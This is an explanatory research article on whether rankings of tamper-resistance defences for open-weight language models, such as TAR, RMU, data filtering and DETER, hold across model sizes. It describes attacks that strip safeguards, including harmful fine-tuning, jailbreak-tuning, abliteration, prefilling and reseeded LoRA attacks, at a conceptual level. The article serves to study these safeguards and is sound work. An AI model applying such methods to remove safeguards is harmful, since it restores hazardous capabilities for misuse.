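# Do tamper-resistance rankings from small open models hold for larger models and other model families?

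## Tamper-resistance rankings and why they come from small models

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change by editing its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a language model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a prompt. Developers train safeguards into the weights before release, most often a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A company that serves a model from its own computers can also add filters, monitor for abuse and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses these options at release, because copies are then on machines it does not control. The only remaining safeguards are in the weights, which anyone with a copy can edit.

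Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations it computes while producing an answer, so that its safeguards weaken. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays useful. In the past few years, researchers have proposed dozens of defences, which are methods developers apply before release to make safeguards harder to undo. Researchers rank these defences by attacking defended models and scoring the results. Most rankings come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the leading open-weight models of late 2026 have a trillion or more.

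### How a safeguard comes undone

Most tampering is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This saving lets attackers, like other users, fine-tune a model on modest hardware.

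A little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards because ordinary refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune are often only removing the refusals, since the model already had the harmful knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that conventional safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights from one batch of examples.

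Several classes of attack recur in the literature. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Jailbreak-tuning adds wording meant to bypass refusals to these examples, so that the model learns to comply when it sees that wording. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data but can still weaken a safeguard, so a user may do so by accident. Removal of the refusal direction, or "abliteration", deletes a single pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusals. Latent perturbation alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. Response prefilling supplies the first few words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. Prefilling is not strictly tampering, since it does not directly change weights or activations, but anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do it, and a defence that ignores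 it offers little protection.

The attack budget is the amount of training steps, tokens, computation or search trials an attacker may use. Defence developers and outside testers have disagreed widely about the budget needed to bring a suppressed behaviour or capability back to a stated level. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, cites a review on this point, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2025). Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent attackers find that state-of-the-art defences resist only several hundred.

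### Refusal defences and knowledge removal

A refusal defence tries to keep the model declining harmful requests after tampering. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced, and it works by simulating attacks during training. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round the procedure takes the current weights θ, runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on them (64 steps in the main experiments), and measures how harmful the model has become at points along the way. It then discards the attacked version and adjusts the original weights in the direction that should make such an attack less successful. A second term penalises drift on ordinary text, so that the model keeps its general ability. Training minimises

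λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E averages over the simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived the attack, L_retain measures damage to ordinary performance, and the two λs set the balance between them. An exact calculation would have to differentiate through the whole attack, which is impractical with billions of parameters. TAR approximates by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to θ.

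The choice of L_TR matters a good deal. For refusals it is a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful completion. TAR can also protect against the recovery of hazardous knowledge. For that use, Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's prediction error made the error spike in the first few steps of the attack and stay low afterwards, which would not stop an attacker who kept training. Maximising entropy, the uncertainty in the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout its run.

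Knowledge removal tries to leave the model without the dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds little behind them. Unlearning attempts this on a finished model. The standard example is RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li and colleagues proposed in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU works on the activations h(x) at one layer partway through the network. It draws a random direction u once and keeps it fixed. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations towards c·u, where c is a large constant, so that they carry little information about what the text says. On ordinary text, training holds the activations close to those of the original model, h₀(x). The loss is

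‖h(x_hazardous) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_ordinary) − h₀(x_ordinary)‖²

with α setting the weight on ordinary text. Later layers then receive noise where they would have received, say, virology. But RMU changes only a few layers, and much of the machinery that stored the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the network. This is one reason to suspect that relearning, the recovery of suppressed knowledge through further training, could be cheap.

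Pretraining-data filtering acts much earlier. The developer removes documents on dangerous subjects before training begins, so the model never reads them. An attacker then has to obtain the missing material and train the model on it, whereas a small change to an unlearned model might be enough to uncover what it had learned. Developers can't add a filter to a finished model, so testing one at a new size requires pretraining another model from scratch, which is the most expensive kind of experiment in this field.

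### What the scores measure

StrongREJECT measures harmful compliance. It consists of a set of harmful prompts and an automatic grader, which gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

so that a detailed and persuasive harmful answer scores 1. A model that complies incompetently therefore scores lower than one that complies well. Hossain and colleagues found this in their smallest models, which looked more tamper-resistant than larger ones while refusing at about the same rate. Anyone comparing raw scores across sizes can easily take a weak model for a safe one.

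WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, on the theory that a model without this expert knowledge will lack the hazardous knowledge too. Random guessing scores 25%. In experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but accuracy rose again to an average of 64.9% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. That average somewhat overstates TAR's resistance, since four of the 26 attacks brought accuracy back to 60% or more.

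The comparison ranked five defences. TAR came first in all three subjects, by a wide margin, and an unlearning method called LLMU came second. RMU came third in biosecurity, fourth in chemical security and last in cybersecurity, where less than one percentage point separated the four defences behind TAR. So on a single model, tested by a single set of authors, the top of the order was stable and the bottom was close to a tie. If the order changed on a larger model, TAR losing its lead would therefore be much more significant than a reshuffling of the bottom places, which would mean little.

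MMLU-Pro measures usefulness with reasoning-heavy, ten-choice questions in 14 subjects. Any test of tamper resistance needs a measure like this, because a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless by overwriting its weights with noise. TAR lowered scores on MMLU, an older and easier test. With subjects related to biosecurity left out, the undefended model scored 67.3% and TAR's biosecurity version scored 54.7%.

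An attacker also needs the model to stay useful, so Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% from its level before the attack. Without that rule, the attack that looks strongest may be one that destroyed the model's capabilities. When they maximised harmful compliance alone, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that would agree to nearly any request but give little useful help.

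### Why the tests cluster at 8 billion parameters

The most obvious reason the rankings come from small models is the computing power required. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to apply TAR to one 8-billion-parameter model. Their knowledge-restriction runs had 750 rounds with 64 simulated-attack steps each, so the simulated attacks alone took 48,000 training steps, all on versions of the model that the procedure then discards. They list the computational burden of larger models among the method's limitations. Evaluation also takes a lot of computing power, because a fair test has to search for the attacker's best settings. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for nearly every pairing of model and attack. Kuo and colleagues used attacks that need no training, but they still had to train the defended models they attacked, and they worked with models of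 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Small models are also convenient to test because developers of several defences have published defended checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), many of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues tested five of these. Using published checkpoints tests each defence as its developers built it, so a poor result can't be blamed on a faulty reimplementation. A shared base model also makes the comparison cleaner. In their own comparison of refusal defences, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model, RepNoise on Llama-2-7B and R2D2 on Zephyr-7B. After tampering, jailbreak attempts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 74.5% against RepNoise and 78.3% against R2D2. Some of that gap may come from the base models, but the figures don't show how much. Testing every defence on Llama-3-8B avoids this problem, but the resulting ranking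 is only for that model.

Each defence also has its own learning rate, number of training passes and balance between safety and usefulness, and the published defaults suit the models its developers used. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, they took their defaults from the original papers' configurations for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of these defaults failed even at that size. CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data, made the model forget much of what it knew at the recommended 50 passes, so they cut the number to 5. For SDD, which trains a model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant answers, they raised the learning rate fortyfold because the original value had little effect. A defence that fails at 70 billion parameters might be a bad defence, or it might be a good one with settings meant for a much smaller model. Finding out which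 requires retuning it on the larger model, which is again expensive.

The most worrying open-weight models today are far above this size range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026).

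Llama-3-8B, by contrast, is a dense model and uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 350 times its size by total parameters and 13 times by active ones, and it is not obvious which figure matters for tampering. The total matters a great deal for cost. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi's weights fill 5.6 terabytes. Nine machines like the one that trained TAR could barely hold them, and training would need more memory.

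There is little evidence from models of intermediate size. Hossain and colleagues made some exploratory runs at 32 and 70 billion parameters, but the models had no defences, so the runs can't be used to rank them. It is therefore unknown whether the rankings transfer. For example, TAR might outlast RMU on a dense Llama model with 8 billion parameters but not on a mixture-of-experts model from another family that is a hundred times larger. Undoing either defence on the larger model could also take an attacker more effort, less or about the same.

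## What it means for a ranking to transfer, and how to measure it

A ranking transfers if it is the same on a larger or different model. That can mean three things. The order may hold, so that if TAR outlasts RMU at 8 billion parameters, it also outlasts RMU at 70 billion. The size of the advantage may hold, so that if undoing TAR takes ten times as much training as undoing RMU on the small model, it takes about ten times as much on the large one. Or the attack budget may hold, so that a safeguard that survives 5,000 fine-tuning steps on the small model also survives 5,000 on the large one.

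A defence's recovery budget is the attack budget needed to bring the suppressed behaviour or capability back to a stated level. The claim that these budgets transfer is the strongest, because if every budget stays the same, so do the ratios between them and their order. The order can hold without the budgets holding, since every budget could fall a hundredfold on the larger model and leave the order unchanged. A researcher choosing which method to work on next needs only the order. A developer deciding whether TAR is worth the loss of usefulness needs the ratio between its budget and those of other defences. Anyone deciding whether a trillion-parameter model is safe to release needs the budget itself, which is the hardest of the three to infer from a small model.

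### Counting the pairs that agree

Order is the easiest to measure. Take every pair of defences and check whether both models put the same one ahead. Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which they do. Kendall's tau, an older statistic, uses the same counts:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered differently) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order.

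Both statistics count every pair equally, which can mislead. The five defences that Tamirisa and colleagues compared make ten pairs. If TAR dropped from first place to last on a larger model and the other four kept their order, four pairs would flip and decision accuracy would be 60%. If TAR stayed first and the other four reversed, six pairs would flip and decision accuracy would be 40%. The second case would count as the worse failure of transfer on both statistics, although TAR had the only large lead. A sensible test would leave out pairs whose scores are too close to rank reliably on either model.

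Rankings of only a few defences can also agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings match completely one time in six with three defences, and one time in 120 with five.

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they choose training data, because they can't afford to train a full-size model on every candidate dataset. They train small models instead and assume that the best dataset for those will also be best for the large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which fix chance elements of a training run such as the order of the data. The ranking at 150 million parameters took roughly 2% of the computation and matched the order at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, leaving about 60 pairs wrong.

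Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted the order on ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, almost the only way to do better than chance was to partly train the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

This is mildly encouraging for tamper resistance. But the increase from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than sevenfold, far smaller than the increase from Llama-3-8B to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Also, no attacker was working against the datasets.

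Settings matter as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed which version was better. Their explanation starts from a single step of size η, which changes the loss on held-out text by roughly

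−η·G + ½·η²·H

where G measures how well the training data points the model towards the held-out text and H measures curvature. When η is tiny, the dataset with the larger G wins. When η is larger, the curvature term can outweigh that advantage.

Small models trained at a standard learning rate ranked 23 datasets very differently from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models were trained at a far lower learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. This fix is not much use for tampering, since attackers choose their own learning rates. But identical settings do not make a comparison fair there either, which is another reason to retune defences, and the attacks on them, for a larger model.

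### How an order can flip

Even a perfect measurement at one size can give the wrong order at another. Suppose that recovery cost follows a power law,

C = a·N^b

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and C is in thousands of tokens. Defence A costs an attacker 100·N^(−0.5), so it weakens as models grow. Defence B costs 40 at every size. All these numbers are invented.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Cost to undo A (thousands of tokens) | Cost to undo B (thousands of tokens) | Ahead |
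|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | A |
| 3 | 58 | 40 | A |
| 6.25 | 40 | 40 | tie |
| 8 | 35 | 40 | B |
| 70 | 12 | 40 | B |

A researcher with only a 1-billion-parameter model would recommend A by a wide margin, and at 70 billion parameters A would be much the worse choice. Two power laws with different exponents always cross exactly once, at

N = (a_A / a_B)^(1 / (b_B − b_A))

which here is 2.5² = 6.25. The crossing may lie far outside the range of sizes that anyone builds, in which case it does no harm.

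Between 1 and 3 billion parameters the order holds, but A's advantage shrinks from 2.5 times to about 1.4 times. A researcher who tested both sizes would have some warning of the flip only if they recorded the advantage as well as the order. If B weakened at the same rate as A and followed 40·N^(−0.5), A would keep its lead of 2.5 times at every size. The order and the advantage would both transfer perfectly, but at 70 billion parameters an attacker could undo either defence with about an eighth of the tokens needed at 1 billion.

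In principle, one could predict a crossing by testing at several sizes, fitting a curve for each defence and extending the curves. Two sizes are enough to fit a and b, but checking whether a power law is the right shape takes at least a third. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extending curves in their dataset experiments, and none beat ranking at one small size with the same amount of computation. They often saw trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

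### Tokens and shares of pretraining

The amount of computation an attacker needs depends on both the absolute number of training tokens and the model's size. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N here is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 40,000 tokens needed to undo B in the invented example therefore take 70 times as much computation on a model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 1 billion.

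The number of tokens needed to undo a safeguard doesn't show how large the attack is relative to pretraining. If developers pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter, the ratio in *DataDecide*, the small one sees 100 billion tokens and the large one 7 trillion. An attack that undoes safeguard B with 40,000 tokens on either model then uses 400 billionths of the small model's pretraining tokens and about 6 billionths of the large model's. The attacker's alternative is to train a comparable model without the safeguard. Relative to that alternative, B is 70 times weaker on the large model, even though the attack takes the same number of tokens.

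Giving only the share of pretraining tokens is just as misleading. One per cent of pretraining would be 1 billion tokens for the small model and 70 billion for the large one, and an attacker might have enough compute for only the first. Papers therefore need to give both the token count and the share. Many give only the number of fine-tuning steps, which is worse than either, because two attacks of 1,000 steps can use very different amounts of text per step.

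### How stable a ranking is on one model

How consistently a ranking repeats on a single model limits how precisely anyone can measure its transfer to other models. If running the same test twice on one model puts only 80% of pairs in the same order, 80% agreement between a small model and a large one is about as good as anyone could expect.

Whether the order of a pair repeats depends on the gap between the two scores and the noise in each. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their seed. If the noise is that large and follows a bell curve, comparing one run of each option would give the correct order about 64% of the time when the true gap is 1 point. It would almost never reverse a true gap of 10 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports the same pattern across benchmarks on the *DataDecide* models, with a correlation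 of 0.79 between the signal-to-noise ratio at small sizes and decision accuracy.

If attacks undo every defence early on, the scores bunch together near that of the undefended model, and the order among them is mostly noise. A different order on a larger model would then be no evidence against transfer, and the same order would be little evidence for it. The order also wouldn't be much use to a developer, since all the defences fail.

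Results can vary far more between runs of a fine-tuning attack than between ordinary training runs. The best-known demonstration dates from December 2024, when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran published attacks on two early defences, TAR and RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into random noise. Its developers had fed the attack its examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

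TAR did no better. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 45%. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model. The published figures all fell within the range of the reruns, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at MIT, also reports attacks that succeed from some random starting points and fail from others.

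Results varied with the training code, its settings and the test format, as well as with the seed. When Qi and colleagues replaced the defence developers' own training code with a widely used library and kept the nominal settings, the attacks became stronger and more consistent. A small change to the training settings had a similar effect on TAR. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, no better than guessing, when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. With no tampering in between, the same model scored above 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o find the answer in its free-text replies. TAR's developers later released a version without this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

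An attacker can repeat a failed attack, so the average run is a poor guide to security. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 30% of the time works at least once in five tries 83% of the time. The choice between average and worst case can also reverse a ranking. For example, if five attacks on one defence each bring accuracy back to 45%, while on another defence four attacks leave it at 25% and one restores it to 65%, the second defence is better on average (33% against 45%) but worse in the worst case (65% against 45%).

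Averages also depend on which attacks the tester includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in an early version of the TAR paper were variants of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence, so the most effective attack had little influence on the average. A tester with a different mix of attacks could have ranked the defences differently on the same model.

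Qi and colleagues also found reason to doubt that either defence had removed the behaviour or knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of the suppressed behaviour, and training the TAR model on the material it was meant to retain restored much of its biosecurity accuracy. They suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, which would help explain why luck mattered so much. It would also be a reason to doubt that rankings transfer, because training may not be equally unstable on a model of another size.

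### One score for eleven models

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to put models from several families on a single scale. They attacked each model with 500 steps of full fine-tuning, or at most about 8.2 million tokens, using four kinds of training data. Every 100 steps they measured safety, which they define as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability, the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The score at step t is

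TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

and the tamper resistance integral, or TRI, adds this up over the whole attack. Judging by the published values, they then divide by the attack's length, so that the TRI is an average. A model that holds out for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
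| 1 | Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | none | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | none | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | none | 0.194 |
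| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the changes, and representation rerouting disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful material. TAR came first by a wide margin in its developers' comparison but is last here. (Dahlgren and Muhamed's text gives its score as 0.161, which would still be last.) Its safety averaged 0.917 but its capability averaged only 0.144, so their product is small. Hossain and colleagues, who measure harmful compliance instead of knowledge, report that a released TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's.

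TAR's safety figure is suspiciously good because it implies that the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Presumably the model often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, which would lower its capability score too. A model this broken is of little use, so last place may be fair, but the result is weak evidence of how well TAR hides knowledge.

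The formula also makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. If a model without any defence has accuracy x on both the biosecurity questions and the general benchmarks, its score is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 50% and 0.16 when x is 80%. Above 50%, a more knowledgeable model scores lower even if it is no easier to tamper with. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that tamper resistance appears unrelated to parameter count, since Qwen3 1.7B scores higher than both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 model. But the TRI could hide a real relationship or create a false one.

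Dahlgren and Muhamed also checked how much the score depends on the attack's settings. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per step, lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. They call the rankings stable because this change of 0.022 is much smaller than the range of the whole table, but it is larger than seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring ranks. If the other scores stayed the same, the change would put the undefended Llama below the version with representation rerouting, and that defence would seem slightly better than no defence instead of worse. The direction of the change is also odd, since an attack with less data per step should, if anything, do less damage.

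Each accuracy comes from only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points when a model gets half of them right. Asking every model the same questions cancels only some of that error when the models are compared. The defended models are versions of Llama 3, while the undefended 8-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.1, so the lead of 0.005 for latent adversarial training may not be due to the defence.

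Using 0.022 as a rough noise threshold, we can distinguish the models in 44 of the table's 55 pairs. The four 8-billion-parameter Llama models form six of the 55 pairs. Among them, TAR is clearly behind the other three, and latent adversarial training is ahead of representation rerouting by 0.024, but neither of those two is distinguishable from no defence.

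## Defences trained from scratch at several model sizes

The models in *TamperTest* came from developers who used different data and training methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between two scores comes from size. A scale ladder, which is a series of models that one team trains from scratch with a single recipe, avoids most of this problem. Only the model size and the amount of training text change, and the text usually grows in proportion to size. If two defences swap ranks between the smallest and largest models, size is the most likely cause.

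Most studies that train models from scratch at several sizes stop below 2 billion parameters because pretraining is expensive. The studies below also test only knowledge removal, so they provide no evidence about refusal defences such as TAR's refusal version.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about weapons for anyone to measure what a defence has removed, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a model that was ignorant of medicine but good at everything else, including biology, the closest subject.

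Document filtering, which drops every document that a classifier flags as medical, is imprecise. The classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the text in them was medical. Most of the remaining documents contained at least a few medical words.

The other two methods work on individual tokens. For example, a classifier might mark "inserted the catheter" as medical in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". Under token masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions of the three marked words. The model can still use those words as context for predicting "before lunch". Token removal replaces the marked words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. This makes the sentence less coherent but leaves no medical content to learn from.

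Before any tampering, both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. These figures measure the model's lack of medical knowledge at release, but tamper resistance depends on how long that lack lasts under attack.

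In a relearning test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each defended model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several learning rates on each model and kept the one that reached this level in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU, the unlearning method, was the easiest to undo. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, token masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

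Rathi and Radford report the computation each attack needed as a share of the computation used in pretraining. By that measure every defence weakened as models grew, and RMU weakened fastest, so the gap between RMU and filtering widened with size. The choice of unit affects the general decline, since the 1.8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 30 times as much text as the 61-million-parameter one. The ratio between two defences on the same model is unaffected, because both figures are divided by the same amount of pretraining computation.

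This is the clearest evidence so far that how much one defence outperforms another can depend on model size. If the trend holds, a test on small models would understate how much worse RMU is than filtering on large models. The test would still rank the two defences correctly, unless the models were so small that the gap had closed or reversed.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built a similar ladder with the same architecture, the same collection of educational web pages and the same stand-in subject. It has four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their own method, also called DETER, starts with document filtering and then uses some of the removed documents against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which changes the weights so that the model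 predicts them worse. In its simplest form the step is

θ ← θ + c·η·∇L_medical(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, η is the current learning rate, L_medical is the prediction error on medical text and c sets the strength of the suppression. In the main experiments c was 5. The ordinary steps in between limit the damage to other subjects, and the extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with document filtering alone, token removal (which they call token filtering) and RMU. They used the PubMed relearning test and again searched for the attacker's best learning rate on each model. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens the attacker needed for recovery under each defence, as a multiple of the number needed under document filtering at the same model size. Token counts, in millions, are in brackets.

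| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.00 (0.13) | 1.26 (0.16) | 1.34 (0.17) | 3.05 (0.39) |
| 224 million | 1.00 (0.12) | 1.51 (0.18) | 1.43 (0.17) | 4.07 (0.47) |
| 521 million | 1.00 (0.12) | 1.50 (0.18) | 1.40 (0.16) | 13.53 (1.58) |
| 1.03 billion | 1.00 (0.10) | 2.16 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.15) | 20.36 (2.09) |

DETER ranks first and document filtering last at every size. RMU ranks above token filtering at 113 million parameters and below it from 224 million on, so one of the six pairs of defences changes order between the smallest and largest models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, between those two models.

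Four defences are too few for this agreement to be strong evidence of transfer. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 agree with the small model's order at least this well (the order itself and the three that swap one pair of neighbours), so a random ranking would do as well one time in six. Document filtering was also partly bound to come last, because Glarou and Jaggi added DETER and RMU to models they had already filtered. Treating that last place as given leaves three defences and three pairs. Tau then drops to 0.33, and half of the possible orders would agree at least as well.

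However, the one change in ranking, between RMU and token filtering, is probably not real. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so the attack overcame document filtering in about three steps at every size. RMU led token filtering by only about a quarter of a step at 113 million parameters, and token filtering's lead at 224 and 521 million was no bigger. The gap was clear only at 1.03 billion parameters, where token filtering led by 1.7 steps. But at that size Glarou and Jaggi had raised the share of tokens that token filtering hides from 15% to 20%, which may explain its larger lead. If we leave out this pair because the differences are too small to rank reliably, the other five pairs agree across model sizes.

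DETER's growing lead is much harder to dismiss. Glarou and Jaggi also changed DETER's suppression strength at 1.03 billion parameters, but they lowered it, from c = 5 to c = 3. In their tests on the three smaller models, weaker suppression generally meant less resistance, so the change probably didn't create the lead. The lead didn't come from sacrificing usefulness either, since the DETER model was closer to the unfiltered model on ordinary text than the RMU and token-filtered models were.

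Still, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. The three runs behind each figure differ only in the order of the attacker's data, so they don't show how much the result would vary between pretraining runs. Such chance differences are unlikely to explain a twentyfold lead, but they could easily reverse the order of RMU and token filtering.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, is a more serious worry. The main experiments used Muon, which Rathi and Radford had tried on their own series of model sizes and dropped because it undertrained the larger models. Glarou and Jaggi tested AdamW, the more common choice, on only the two smallest sizes. DETER still came first, ahead of RMU and document filtering, and its lead over document filtering grew from 1.93 times to 3.35 times. But they had also raised c from 2 to 3, so size may not account for all of the growth.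 The jump to 13 and 20 times was measured only with Muon.

The absolute number of tokens needed to undo a defence also changed a good deal with the optimizer. At 113 million parameters, undoing document filtering took 0.27 million tokens with AdamW and 0.13 million with Muon, a bigger difference than any between the model sizes tested for document filtering.

As model size increases, DETER gets stronger when measured by the number of tokens needed for recovery, but somewhat weaker when that number is taken as a share of pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed rose more than fivefold while the pretraining text grew ninefold, so the share fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. For document filtering, the share fell proportionally much further, from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

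### Why RMU and document filtering swap places

Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to undo than document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found it harder at every size. They used RMU differently. Rathi and Radford treated it as an alternative to filtering, so their RMU models had to suppress medical knowledge they had already learned. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models whose training data they had already filtered. Undoing RMU on such a model leaves roughly a filtered model, which still has to learn the medical knowledge. RMU on top of filtering should therefore take at least about as much effort to undo as filtering alone, and the table fits this, with RMU adding between 34% and 47%.

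The two rankings contain different defences under the same name, so the difference between them is not a failure of transfer. The trends still disagree, because RMU did worse relative to filtering as model size increased in Rathi and Radford's models, but not in Glarou and Jaggi's.

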